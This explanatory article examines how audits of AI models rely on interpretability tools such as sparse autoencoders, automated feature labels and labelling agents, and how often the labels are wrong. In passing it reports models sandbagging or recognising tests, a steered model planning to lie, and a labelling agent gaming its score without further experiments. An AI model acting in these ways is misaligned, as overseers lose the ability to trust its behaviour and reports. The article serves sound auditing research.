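# How much human interpretation do interpretability tools need before an audit can rely on them?

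## What do interpretability tools report, and where does someone have to interpret it?

Interpretability research studies what happens inside an AI model between its input and its output. Developers design the process that trains a language model, but they do not design the mechanisms that training produces and in almost all cases do not understand them. Tests that look only at inputs and outputs can therefore miss, for example, a model that underperforms on purpose or behaves well because it has recognised a test. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), a review by 29 researchers, lists monitoring and auditing AI systems among the field's main goals.

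An audit here is an investigation that ends in a finding about a particular model, either that it has some harmful tendency or that the auditor looked for one and found none. Findings are written in words, but a model's internals are only numbers, so someone or something has to translate them, and the translation can be wrong.

### From activations to features

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a long list of numbers, called an activation, for each token. The activation encodes the model's internal state at that point. In some parts of the model, each number is the output of one neuron, a single unit of the network.

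Reading an activation neuron by neuron works badly because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages browsers send to fetch web pages) and Korean text. An auditor who sees a strong output from that neuron learns almost nothing.

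One likely cause of polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated concepts, is superposition. A network can represent more concepts than it has neurons if it gives each concept its own combination of neurons, which amounts to a direction in the space of possible activations. Most concepts are absent from most texts, so the combinations seldom interfere with each other. Bricken and colleagues also show with a toy calculation that a neuron can become polysemantic without superposition. Suppose a model has a single on-off neuron and faces four equally common situations, each with a different correct next token. If the neuron fires in only one situation, the model predicts that token correctly and guesses among three tokens in the other situations, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires in two, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss falls to ln 2,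 about 0.7. Because training lowers the loss, it favours the neuron that fires in two situations.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to undo the mixing. It is a small second network, which researchers train on the activations of the model under study to rewrite each one as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary:

$$\mathbf{x} \approx \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

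Here **x** is the activation, **b** is a constant, each **d**ᵢ is a direction in the dictionary, called a feature, and fᵢ(**x**) is how strongly that feature is present. Training penalises the SAE for rebuilding the activation inaccurately and for using many features at once, so for any token nearly all the fᵢ are zero. The activation for the word "bridge" in a travel article might be rebuilt from a large amount of a Golden Gate Bridge feature, a small amount of a transport infrastructure feature, and some others.

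Bricken and colleagues expanded 512 neurons into as many as 131,072 features. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) then applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, at the time a commercial Anthropic model, with dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token. The activations rebuilt from these features accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the originals, leaving up to 35% unexplained.

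The word "feature" is also somewhat ambiguous. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), which describes a large open collection of SAEs from Google, prefers "latents" for the learned directions and keeps "features" for the concepts that the model is thought to use. The latents are not guaranteed to match those concepts.

### What the user gets to read

Tools built on activations differ in how much reading they leave to the person at the other end.

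| Output | What the user receives | What the user still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Raw activations | Long lists of numbers for every token | Everything |
| Top-activating examples | The passages on which one feature is strongest | Spot what the passages share, name it, judge whether it is relevant |
| Label | A short phrase for the feature | Decide whether the phrase is right and what follows from it |
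| Free-text description | A few paragraphs about one activation | Decide which statements to believe |
| Auditing agent's report | A finding, with supporting evidence | Accept it or reject it |

To get top-activating examples, researchers run a large body of text through the model and keep the passages where the feature is strongest. Labelling usually starts with a language model reading the same passages and summarising what they share. Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) object in *SAEVerbalizer* that this summary describes what the examples have in common, which may differ from what the feature represents inside the model. A second language model often scores the label.

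Activation explainers are language models that researchers train to describe another model's activations in free text. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), which announces one such tool, contrasts it with SAEs, whose outputs "trained researchers need to carefully interpret".

An auditing agent is an AI agent that investigates a model with a set of tools and writes up what it finds. It does more of the interpretation itself than the other tools do. *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, a research agenda by Barez at the University of Oxford, sketches a system for users who know nothing about how models work internally. In its example, a family doctor questions a model's diagnosis. An agent turns the doubt into a hypothesis about the model's components, picks the tools to test it, repairs the fault and reports back, without showing the doctor any features.

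Tools lower in the table leave less interpretation to the user, but the total amount stays roughly the same because models do what people used to do, which makes the work harder to see. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), the technical paper on Anthropic's tool, describes SAE features as needing a "sometimes-difficult interpretative step" by a human or a model.

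### Four steps from numbers to a verdict

That interpretation has four steps. First, the auditor chooses which conversation, which layer and which of the many thousands of features to examine. Second, the auditor names what is there. Third, the auditor links the name to a behaviour, for instance by taking activity in a feature labelled "flattery" as a sign that the model is flattering someone. Fourth, the auditor reaches a verdict. A person or a language model can take any of these steps.

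Sharkey and colleagues instead have researchers decompose a network into parts, describe what each part does, and then validate the description. Describing is the same as naming, but none of the four steps corresponds to validating. That is the weak point of an audit that relies on labels, because it can go from choosing a feature to reaching a verdict without anyone testing the name. Sharkey and colleagues consider a description only a hypothesis until someone has tested it, and they complain that researchers in the field have commonly treated hypotheses as conclusions. They propose testing how well people can make predictions from the description. A correct label should let an auditor predict which new texts will activate the feature, and what the model will do differently when someone strengthens the feature or switches it off.

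Top-activating examples alone cannot establish what a feature represents. They show what tends to be present when the feature fires, which may not be what causes it to fire. People also tend to see familiar concepts in them. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment on BERT, an early language model from Google, in which people gave the same direction very different meanings depending on which dataset the examples came from. People can often find a plausible meaning even for arbitrarily chosen directions.

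### The spy story

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a company's booking assistant misleads customers. She has an SAE for the model, a label for every feature, and ten thousand logged conversations.

She first searches the labels for words about lying, finds a feature labeled "deceiving the user", and ranks the conversations by how strongly it fires. In the top conversation, a customer planning a child's spy-themed birthday party asks whether the deposit on the hall is refundable. The assistant says yes, which is wrong because the venue changed its terms a week earlier and the assistant has the old ones. The feature is active throughout the reply.

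A language model, not the auditor, named this feature "deceiving the user" months earlier, based on the twenty passages on which the feature was strongest. All twenty came from thrillers and film scripts in which undercover agents lie to the people they are talking to, so the name is a reasonable summary of the passages, but it is a false description of the feature. The feature responds to stories about spies, whether or not anybody in them is lying, and it would respond just as readily to a museum's page about cipher machines. The error enters at naming, and it affected the search that led the auditor to this conversation, because the search relied on that name.

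She then links the name to the behaviour. The "deceiving the user" feature was on while the assistant discussed the deposit, so the assistant was deceiving the customer about the deposit. The verdict follows, and the audit report says: *In at least one conversation the assistant knowingly gave a customer false refund terms. Internal evidence indicates deceptive intent.*

Most of the evidence for that finding would hold up if checked. The answer was false, the feature was active, and the database does hold that label. But the assistant was repeating an out-of-date record, so lying is the wrong interpretation. The company might now spend weeks training the assistant to be more honest, and the assistant would still quote the old terms.

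A small test, which researchers call a counterfactual prompt edit, would have exposed the mistake. If the auditor changes the spy party to a dinosaur party and runs the conversation again, the feature stops activating, but the model still gives the wrong answer about the deposit.

The bad label can also make an audit miss a lie. Suppose that in another conversation the assistant lies about a cancellation fee and nobody mentions spies. The feature doesn't activate, so the audit doesn't flag the conversation. *The Secret Agenda* (2025) reports this kind of failure in experiments where models lied in a game. Automated labelling had tied some features to dishonesty, with labels such as "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation", but most of them stayed inactive in most of the deceptive transcripts. Only a feature for "secrecy in interactions" fired reliably.

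Even when a feature's label is correct, inferring the model's behaviour from it is not safe. Templeton and colleagues distinguish between knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying. When they asked Claude 3 Sonnet innocuous questions about itself, the most active features included one for AI escaping human control and threatening humanity. They warn against reading malice into this, since a model might use such a feature while explaining that it has been trained to be harmless.

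Real features are also messier than the invented one. A feature can respond to fiction and still influence what a model does. Parts of the top examples for the "biding time" and "secrecy" features in Claude 3 Sonnet read like film dialogue, with people enduring humiliation until they can take revenge. From these examples alone, an auditor might label both as fiction features. But when Templeton and colleagues fixed the secrecy feature at five times its maximum natural strength, the model planned, in its written reasoning, to lie to the user. The experiment shows what the feature can cause at a strength it never reaches by itself, but not that the model is deceiving anyone whenever the feature is on.

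### Leads and evidence

The harm a wrong label does depends on how the auditor uses it. In hypothesis generation, the tool's output suggests an explanation, which the auditor then tests by other means. In that use, the wrong label "deceiving the user" would have wasted only the few minutes it took her to change the party theme. Hypothesis discrimination requires a more reliable tool, because the auditor uses the output itself to decide between explanations, in this case between a lie and an honest mistake, and a wrong label leads to a wrong finding.

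The case for the first use is fairly strong. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) argues that other methods already work well for acting on concepts researchers have chosen in advance, and that SAEs are better suited to finding unexpected concepts, which then serve as hypotheses for further study. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give an example from Anthropic's testing. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and the free-text descriptions suggested that the model was fixated on the idea that the user's first language was really Russian. This led the researchers to the training data, where they found English prompts paired with untranslated foreign-language answers. People can inspect that malformed data whether or not they trust the descriptions. Anthropic says it reads the descriptions for recurring themes and seeks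 independent support before fully trusting a finding.

Sharkey and colleagues add that even a crude lead can be useful. A method that cannot distinguish features that recognise deception from mechanisms that cause it will flag both, so the ones that matter will be among the leads. Checking every lead protects an auditor against false alarms, but the auditor can still miss a real lie if the feature does not activate during it.

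The second use occurs wherever a tool's output leads to a conclusion without a person reviewing it. An auditing agent that weighs labels or descriptions and names a hidden fault is using them as evidence unless it also runs its own tests. Some measurements also use them as evidence. Anthropic reports that on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming test, the descriptions indicated that Claude was aware of being evaluated. That figure is based on what a tool wrote, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot check it against the truth, because nobody can observe what the model believes. They can only check that the measure changes as expected, for instance that it falls when they make the test inputs more realistic.

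### Why scale pushes the person out

Much of the difficulty is that the tools report more than people can read. A person who spent one minute on each feature in Templeton and colleagues' largest dictionary, which covers one layer of one model, would need around 280 working years. Skipping the roughly 65% of features that never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens would still leave about a century of work.

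Open collections are of similar size. Google DeepMind (2024) released more than 400 SAEs for two models, with over 30 million features in total. That collection's successor, Gemma Scope 2, covers every layer and sub-layer of five models, with dictionaries of 16,000 to 1 million entries. Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring the insides of models, announced 8.6 million neurons for nine models in November 2026, along with 1.3 million explanations from its community. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) points out that every feature needs its own description, and uses language models to write them.

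With this many features, it is hard to avoid having a machine name them, but Sharkey and colleagues judged in 2025 that fully automating the methods then available would not produce satisfactory explanations of model behaviour. Large dictionaries also make chance matches more likely. With up to 300 active features per token, a 1,000-token conversation can contain 300,000 activations, and an agent that searches them for alarming labels will probably find some. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) argues that reading examples by hand is subjective and does not scale, that automated scores measure the quality of an explanation and not whether the feature is genuine, and that none of the usual methods limits the share of false discoveries among the features researchers report.

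## How are labels written and scored without a person?

Most labelling tools still follow a method that Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) introduced at OpenAI in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. They had GPT-4 label every neuron in GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model, and then score the labels. Researchers now use much the same procedure on SAE features.

### Write a label, then predict from it

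The method starts from top-activating examples. Bills and colleagues ran 50,000 passages through the model and kept the 20 on which each neuron fired most strongly, as Atkinson and Feucht (2024) explain in their course notes, *Automated Interpretability*.

An explainer model reads these passages, along with the feature's strength at each token, and writes a short label. Another model, the simulator, gets only the label and some passages without strengths, and predicts how strongly the feature fires on each token, on a scale from 0 to 10. *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a refinement in which researchers average the simulator's possible answers, weighted by their probabilities. If the simulator gives 9 a probability of 70% and 8 a probability of 30%, the prediction is 8.7.

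The score is the Pearson correlation between the real and the simulated strengths:

$$\rho = \frac{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)(s_t-\bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (s_t-\bar s)^2}}$$

Here a_t is the real strength at token t, s_t is the simulated strength, and the bars mark averages. A score of 1 means the two rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, gives the example of a feature that fires on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". Suppose the explainer's label is only "the word 'stop'" and the test passage is "They won't stop now". Counting each word as one token, suppose the feature's real strengths are 0, 0, 9, 1 and the simulated ones are 0, 1, 8, 0. The averages are 2.5 and 2.25. The numerator of the correlation is 49.5 and the denominator is about 50.5, so the correlation is about 0.98.

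That is a nearly perfect score for a label that is too broad. If the test also includes the passage "We reached the stop", the feature does not fire on it, but the simulator, going by the label, predicts 0, 0, 0, 8. The correlation over all eight tokens then drops to 0.63, so the score depends heavily on which passages the researchers test. EleutherAI describes the method as biased toward recall, meaning that it rewards a label for covering the texts where the feature fires and penalizes it too little for covering others.

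Correlation also ignores what the neuron does to the model's output. Bills and colleagues had a stricter test for that, called ablation scoring. They replaced the neuron's real strengths with the simulated ones while the model ran, and measured how far the model's predictions of the next token moved:

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}_x\left[\mathrm{JSD}\left(m_{\text{sim}}(x)\,\|\,m(x)\right)\right]}{\mathbb{E}_x\left[\mathrm{JSD}\left(m_{\text{mean}}(x)\,\|\,m(x)\right)\right]}$$

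JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how much two probability distributions differ. Here m(x) is the normal model's predictions on text x, m_sim(x) is its predictions with the simulated strengths, and m_mean(x) is its predictions with the neuron fixed at its average. A score of 1 means the simulated strengths give the same predictions as the real ones, and 0 means they do no better than the average. The test takes a lot of compute, so Bills and colleagues mostly used correlation, which they found to be a reasonable stand-in.

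OpenAI's own summary, published under the same title, reports labels for all 307,200 neurons. Just over 1,000 of the labels scored at least 0.8, and most of the neurons they described were not very interesting. The vast majority of labels scored poorly, partly because the neurons themselves were hard to explain. In layer 10, the average score was 0.147, according to Atkinson and Feucht, but it rose to 0.718 when the researchers searched for directions that were easier to explain. That result favours labelling learned directions, as SAE researchers now do, over labelling neurons.

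### Five cheaper scores

Simulation is slow because the simulator has to predict a number for every token. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, by Paulo, Mallen and colleagues at EleutherAI, uses a simpler standard for labels. An SAE feature is inactive on nearly all text, so a good label should mainly help a reader distinguish texts where the feature fires from texts where it doesn't. Four of the paper's five scores test this, and the fifth tests the feature's effect on the model's output.

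| Score | What the judge model does | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Reads the label and five texts, and answers 1 or 0 for whether the feature fires in each | $588 per 100,000 features |
| Fuzzing | Reads the label and five texts with some tokens marked, and answers whether the marks are in the right places | $676 per 100,000 features |
| Surprisal | Computes how probable each text is after the label and after a generic description | Two readings of each text by a 70-billion-parameter model |
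| Embedding | Turns the label and the texts into vectors and measures how close they are | About $50 per 100,000 features |
| Intervention | Reads text that the model wrote while researchers amplified the feature, and computes how probable the label is | 60 short generations per feature, plus a search for the right strength |

The prices for detection and fuzzing assume 100 test texts per feature and Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, as the judge. Simulation with the same judge costs $3,600 per 100,000 features if the model predicts all tokens at once, and $18,700 if it predicts them one at a time. Writing the labels costs only about $20 per 100,000 features, so even detection, a cheap test, costs around thirty times as much as writing the labels. For the 34 million features in Templeton and colleagues' largest dictionary, detection alone would cost about $200,000.

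Surprisal scoring works with a base model, which does nothing but predict text. For a text x and label z, the information value of the label is

$$\log p(x \mid z) - \log p(x \mid \tilde z)$$

where z̃ is the generic description "Various unrelated sentences". A correct label should make the texts where the feature fires easier to predict, and should help less with the others. The score is the AUROC of this value, which is the chance that a randomly chosen text where the feature fires gets a higher value than a randomly chosen text where it does not. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Embedding scoring also reports an AUROC, computed from the closeness of the vectors.

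Intervention scoring reverses the direction of the test. The researchers have the model continue a set of prompts twice, once normally and once while they steer it by amplifying the feature. The score is

$$S = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\,\mathbb{E}_{i}\left[\log p(z \mid i)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{g}\left[\log p(z \mid g)\right]\,\right]$$

where i is a continuation with the feature amplified, g is a normal one, and z is again the label. It is high when the amplified text makes the label much easier to guess. Because a strong enough push would make any feature's effect obvious, the researchers compare features only at the same strength, which they measure by how far the model's predictions move from normal.

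This test matters because some features relate to what the model will write next rather than what it has just read. One feature in the paper makes the model produce words about reputation, but the text that triggers it has no simple description, and the feature's detection score was only 0.6. Across features, the paper found a slight negative correlation between fuzzing and intervention scores, so some features that are hard to label from the text that triggers them are easy to describe by their effects.

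The other scores can also disagree, because the judge has a different task in each. The label "URLs or hyperlinks containing query parameters" scored 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation. In fuzzing, the judge only had to tell marked links from other marked words, which is easy. The simulator had to work out which parts of the link the feature responds to, and the label does not specify them. Another label, "Verbs that link a subject to additional information", scored 0.9 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection. The judge could recognise the right verbs when they were marked, but such verbs are too common for the label to help it pick out whole texts. Paulo and colleagues therefore recommend using more than one score. The median label from their pipeline scored about 0.75 on both detection and fuzzing, compared with 0.51 for labels assigned at random.

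### Which texts the models see

The explainer's label depends on the passages it reads. Paulo and colleagues compared labels written from only the passages that activate a feature most strongly with labels written from passages across the whole range of activation strengths. For one feature, the strongest passages led to a label about buffers, meaning things that separate or protect. The wider sample showed that the feature also responds to "buff" and to the television character Buffy, and the resulting broader label scored 0.93 on detection, against 0.74 for the narrow one. For another feature, the strongest passages were clearly about food and led to a label that scored 0.89, while the wider sample led to a vague label about prepositions and articles that scored 0.54. Over hundreds of features, labels from the wider sample scored slightly better on fuzzing and detection.

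The choice of counterexamples matters as much. If the researchers pick them at random, few will contain the word "stop", and the label "the word 'stop'" will pass. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which used automated labelling as one of its measurements, is a recent example of how researchers deal with this. Its pipeline writes labels from one set of articles and tests them on another. It tests each label on up to 50 passages where the feature fires, 50 random ones where it does not, and up to 50 harder ones where a similar feature fires but this one does not. Two models from different companies write the labels, and each judges only the other's.

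The same choices would determine whether a test catches the false label "deceiving the user" on the spy feature. If the test compares passages where the feature fires most strongly with random web pages, the label will score well. A page about spies with no lying in it would lower its score, but the test will include such a page only if the researchers also sample passages where the feature fires more weakly.

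Some methods give the explainer something other than passages. *Not all features are created equal* compares two labelling prompts in use on Neuronpedia. OpenAI's version gives the explainer only passages and activation strengths. Neuronpedia's version adds the tokens that the feature makes more likely, and tells the explainer to work out what kind of feature it has before writing the label. Meng and colleagues train a model to write a label directly from a feature's direction, without collecting passages for each new feature. They still need ordinary labels and passages to prepare the training data, and they use a language model to remove features whose marked words have unrelated meanings.

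### Agents that revise their labels

In all of these pipelines, the explainer writes its label once, and the test results are used only to discard bad labels. OpenAI had already found in 2023 that scores went up when GPT-4 proposed counterexamples and then revised the label based on how the neuron responded. Labelling agents build on this by writing new texts to test a label, running them through the model, and changing the label when the feature does not behave as predicted.

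Han and colleagues' system, SAGE, starts with four candidate labels for each feature and, after each experiment, accepts, rejects or refines them, or designs another test. Neuronpedia's label for one feature in the open model Qwen3-4B was about English negative contractions ending in "n't". The feature did not fire when SAGE tested "won't" and "don't", so SAGE narrowed the label to "can't". Han and colleagues then had a language model write sentences from each system's labels and counted how many made the feature fire at half its maximum strength or more. At layer 23 of another open model, GPT-OSS-20B, that share was 12% for Neuronpedia's labels and 67% for SAGE's, though they tested only ten features per layer. The correlation between predicted and real strengths rose less, from 0.52 to 0.68. *Multi-shot AutoInterp*, which tested a similar loop on features that are hard to interpret, reports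 7.7% greater prediction accuracy than existing methods.

*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) first splits a neuron's behaviour into separate meanings and then improves a label for each one. There were around 2.2 to 2.5 meanings per neuron in two of the models studied and about 5 in the third. Revising the labels raised the correlation score by 0.05 to 0.10, and most of the gain came within five rounds.

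InterpAgent is a more elaborate system, which Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) present in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*. For each candidate label it writes 12 prompts that should make the feature fire and 12 matched controls that should not, and records what the feature does on all of them. It then ranks the candidates on seven metrics:

- Detection, scored as F1, which is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.
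- Fuzzing, in which a language model looks at one or two randomly marked tokens and answers whether they are the ones responsible for the firing.
- A discrimination score called "surprisal AUROC". A language model rates from 0 to 10 how well each text fits the label, and the score is based on the gap between the average ratings of the two groups of texts.
- Embedding similarity, based on the same kind of gap.
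- A t-test of whether the feature fires more strongly on the first group of prompts than on the controls.
- Cohen's d, the difference between the two average strengths divided by their pooled standard deviation.
- A language model's overall rating of how well the label fits the strongest examples.

The agent averages each label's rank over the seven metrics, looks at where the best labels are weakest, and writes new candidates. Two of the metrics share names with scores from Paulo and colleagues but measure something else. The "surprisal AUROC" involves neither surprisal nor an AUROC. The fuzzing score rises when the judge accepts the marked tokens, but the agent marks tokens at random, so an exact label can score lower because it leads the judge to correctly reject them.

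When the loop ends, InterpAgent checks whether the feature is polysemantic. If at least two labels with different meanings have good enough ranks and coherence ratings, and none beats the others across the metrics, it reports all of them. For one feature, it reported both "coding snippets and equations" and "terms related to medical research and methodologies". An auditor given only one of these labels would miss part of what the feature responds to.

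Marin-Llobet and Ferrando report that a revised label beat the original one-shot label for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini as the agent's model, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. These figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because the original competes against up to four revisions. If all five labels were equally good, a revised label would come first 80% of the time by chance. With Gemini 2.5 Pro at one layer, the five labels won almost equally often, between 17.5% and 24.5% of the time each. With GPT-4o mini, the original won more often than the 20% expected by chance.

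The individual cases are more convincing. One feature's original label was about knowledge and understanding in technology and troubleshooting. The agent identified the texts as informal French and revised the label to match. Cohen's d was 0 for the old label and 2.53 for the new one, so only the new label predicted which prompts would make the feature fire. The loop takes about three minutes and costs $0.006 per feature with GPT-4o mini, 34 times as much as a one-shot label.

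### Tools matched to the ways labels fail

Parkhamchuk and Payne designed their agent around specific faults. They checked labels from Delphi, the software that Paulo and colleagues released, and sorted those that fell short into four types. Some were too broad or too narrow, some described the input when the feature was really about the output, some were factually wrong, and some were unreadable. The agent has tools for each:

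- For scope, it can sample passages at all strengths and write texts meant to break its own label, including pairs that differ only in the element the label is about.
- For output features, it can see which tokens the feature promotes and can steer the model.
- For factual errors, it can score a label in the middle of an investigation and start again.
- For readability, it can save observations as it goes and retrieve them before writing the final label.

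On 27 features, the agent's labels averaged 81.6% over detection, fuzzing and embedding scores, and Delphi's one-shot labels averaged 83.8%. Parkhamchuk and Payne found some of the agent's labels clearly better when they read them, but the agent could see its score and tended to work toward raising it instead of explaining the feature. In one run it tested four theories about a feature, then rephrased its label 45 times to gain 2%, without further experiments. It rarely used the steering tool, because knowing what a feature does to the output does not raise a detection or fuzzing score. A simple script that tried several labelling strategies and kept whichever label scored highest got higher scores than both the agent and Delphi.

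At $0.39 to $1.70 per feature, labelling Templeton and colleagues' largest dictionary with such an agent would cost between $13 million and $58 million, so an auditor would have to use it only on a shortlist of features.

The newest of these systems, DAFI, scores the output separately, so the agent cannot ignore it. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, have it write three descriptions of each feature: what makes it fire, what it promotes in the output, and how the two are connected. The input score combines the share of predicted texts that make the feature fire (Act) with the share of near misses that leave it silent (Bnd):

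$$S_{\text{in}} = \frac{2\,\mathrm{Act}\cdot\mathrm{Bnd}}{\mathrm{Act}+\mathrm{Bnd}}$$

A label that scores 90% on coverage and 50% on avoiding false alarms gets 64% overall, below the plain average of 70%, so broad coverage does not make up for false alarms. To test the description of the output, the agent amplifies the feature and records which tokens become more or less likely. The score rises with the share of the increase in likelihood that the description covers, and falls if the description covers tokens that became less likely. A language model grades the connection from 1 to 5.

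DAFI scored 91.4% on input, compared with 78.3% for SAGE, and 66.7% on output, compared with 27.8% for an earlier method, in a test on 100 features of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. DAFI's agent has an advantage because it gets feedback from the same scores while it works. A second judge model, GPT-5.6 Sol, agreed with the original judge on 87% of the pass-or-fail decisions for output and 80% for the connection. DAFI uses about 758,000 tokens per feature, about 45 times as many as InterpAgent.

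Of the 215 features with good descriptions of both input and output, 70.7% fired on one concept and promoted a different one. The two concepts were usually related. For example, one feature fires on tourism and promotes destinations such as Malibu and Kauai. This mismatch is the most important result for auditing because a label based only on input would leave an auditor guessing about the feature's effect.

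### What is left to the user

All of these pipelines automate naming and also test the name. They do much less of the other three steps.

| Pipeline | Choosing where to look | Naming | Linking to a behaviour | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot label with scores | User | Automated | User, except where intervention scoring shows the effect on output | User |
| Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent | User | Automated, with revision | User; steering is available but the agent rarely used it | User |
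| DAFI | User | Automated, with revision | Partly automated: describes which words the feature promotes | User |
| InterpAgent | Partly automated | Automated, with revision | Optional steering test | User |

InterpAgent goes furthest in automating the choice of features, because its second half, FeatureFinder, searches for them from a request such as "find features selective for Spanish text". It uses a statistical test to compare how strongly every feature fires on different groups of prompts, with a correction that limits the expected share of false discoveries. A language model then screens the candidates. For the Romance languages, the search returned 2,453 features and the screening kept 18. The correction limits false claims that a feature fires more on one group than on another, but it doesn't protect against wrong labels. Someone also has to think of the topic first, so FeatureFinder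 would be of little help in finding a fault that nobody suspects.

In an example close to a real audit, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando asked for features related to explosives, found a candidate direction, and suppressed it in Gemma 2 2B. The model became less likely to refuse a dangerous request about explosives, but still answered harmless questions normally and refused an unrelated illicit request. The test used 50 times the normal scale and a handful of prompts, so it shows little about what the direction does in normal use.

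Even correct labels may not be enough for the later steps. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which uses SAE features to study AI agents as they train in a strategic environment, found that single features were often not interesting or actionable even when their labels were right. Patterns became visible only after a language model grouped related features. Before the grouping, a model rated every feature from 1 to 5 for how much it would help someone understand the agents' behaviour, and the pipeline dropped those rated below 3. An auditor who reads only the groups never sees the dropped features, so a rating mistake could remove evidence she needs.

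## How often are the labels wrong, and in what ways?

Meng and colleagues checked the quality of Neuronpedia's labels because they wanted to train their label-writing model on them. They drew 200 features at random from one of the Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries and compared each feature's label with its top-activating examples. For 155 features, the examples had too little in common to show a clear pattern. For the other 45, they judged the label accurate in 23 cases and inaccurate in 22. So 11.5% of the sampled features had both a clear pattern and an accurate label.

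The check covers one layer of one model, Gemma 3 27B, and one dictionary of about 262,000 features. With a sample of 200, the dictionary's true share of good labels could plausibly be from 8% to 17%. Meng and colleagues judged the features themselves, and a more patient reader might have found patterns in some of the 155 they called incoherent. They looked only at text that activates each feature, so a feature with a clear effect on the model's output could still count as incoherent. Good labels were more common among low-numbered features, which this type of SAE prioritises in training, so an auditor who kept to those features would find a higher share than 11.5%.

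A larger study, *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), got a much better result. It covered all 16,384 features from one layer of Gemma 2 9B, an older model. In about two hours, each of three interpretability researchers put around 90 to 100 features into final categories by hand, and a classifier trained on those decisions sorted the rest. The study found good labels for 45% to 51% of the features. Another 43% to 46% fired on examples so mixed that no label could have fitted. For the other 5% to 9%, the examples had a pattern that the labels missed.

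Both studies therefore found that most failures come from features with no visible pattern. When features did have a pattern, the labels missed it in about half of Meng and colleagues' cases, but in only 9% to 16% of cases in the DECODE study. One reason may be that the DECODE researchers judged three labels per feature, each from a different language model, while Meng and colleagues judged only the published one.

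The DECODE totals are also rough, because the classifier made most of the decisions. To test the classifier, Kim and colleagues built a reference set of 233 features that one of them sorted with help from Claude Opus 4.8. They measured agreement with this set by macro-F1, the F1 score averaged over the five categories. The researchers' own decisions scored 0.60 to 0.65, and the classifier's scored 0.23 to 0.29. The classifier probably did better on the whole dictionary, because the system was designed to send ambiguous features to the researchers, which left many hard cases in the reference set.

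A feature with no pattern still has a label in the database, and an auditor can't tell from the label that the pattern is missing. When Kim and colleagues sorted the features by automated scores alone, they classed 58% of the patternless ones in the reference set as well explained.

### Four ways to test a label

Sorting labels into right and wrong doesn't show what is wrong with them. In *FADE*, Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025) gave labels four separate scores, each from 0 to 1, for 1,000 random features from one layer of Gemma 2 2B. They scored Neuronpedia's labels for a dictionary of about 16,000 features and for one of about 65,000. They also wrote new labels for the smaller dictionary with a revised prompt.

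| Score | What it tests | Published labels, 16,000 features | Published labels, 65,000 features | New labels, 16,000 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | Does the feature fire on new texts that a model writes from the label? | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.57 |
| Responsiveness | In ordinary text, does it fire more strongly on passages that fit the label? | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| Purity | Do its strongest activations come only from passages that fit the label? | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
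| Faithfulness | Does changing its strength make the model write about the concept in the label? | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.17 |

The new labels did better on the first three scores, so some of the errors came from how the published labels were written and are fixable. However, Puri and colleagues had used the same scores to improve their prompt, which gave their labels an advantage. The larger dictionary did worse on all four scores. Puri and colleagues suspect that it divides concepts more finely, which makes each piece harder to put into words. That could help explain why Meng and colleagues found so few good labels in a dictionary four times larger again, though Puri and colleagues did not test one of that size.

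### Labels that are too broad or too narrow

Puri and colleagues examined a feature that fires on the expression "under someone's belt", as in "years of experience under her belt", but was labelled "belt". A person or model given only the label will wrongly predict that the feature fires on texts about clothing. The label looks reasonable next to the examples because they all contain the word.

The clarity score is designed to expose such labels. A language model writes new texts from the label, and the researchers compare how strongly the feature fires on these and on random texts from a large collection:

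$$\text{Clarity} = \left|\,2\,P(a_c > a_n) - 1\,\right|$$

Here a_c is the feature's strength on a text written from the label, a_n is its strength on a random text, and P is the share of all pairs in which a_c is higher. If the label is no help, P is one half and the score is 0. If the feature always fires more strongly on texts written from the label, the score is 1. The score is a rescaled AUROC, so the average of 0.43 for published labels corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.72. Many SAE features in the test had low clarity but moderate or high responsiveness and purity. Their labels were close enough for a reader to recognise the right passages, but not precise enough to predict new ones.

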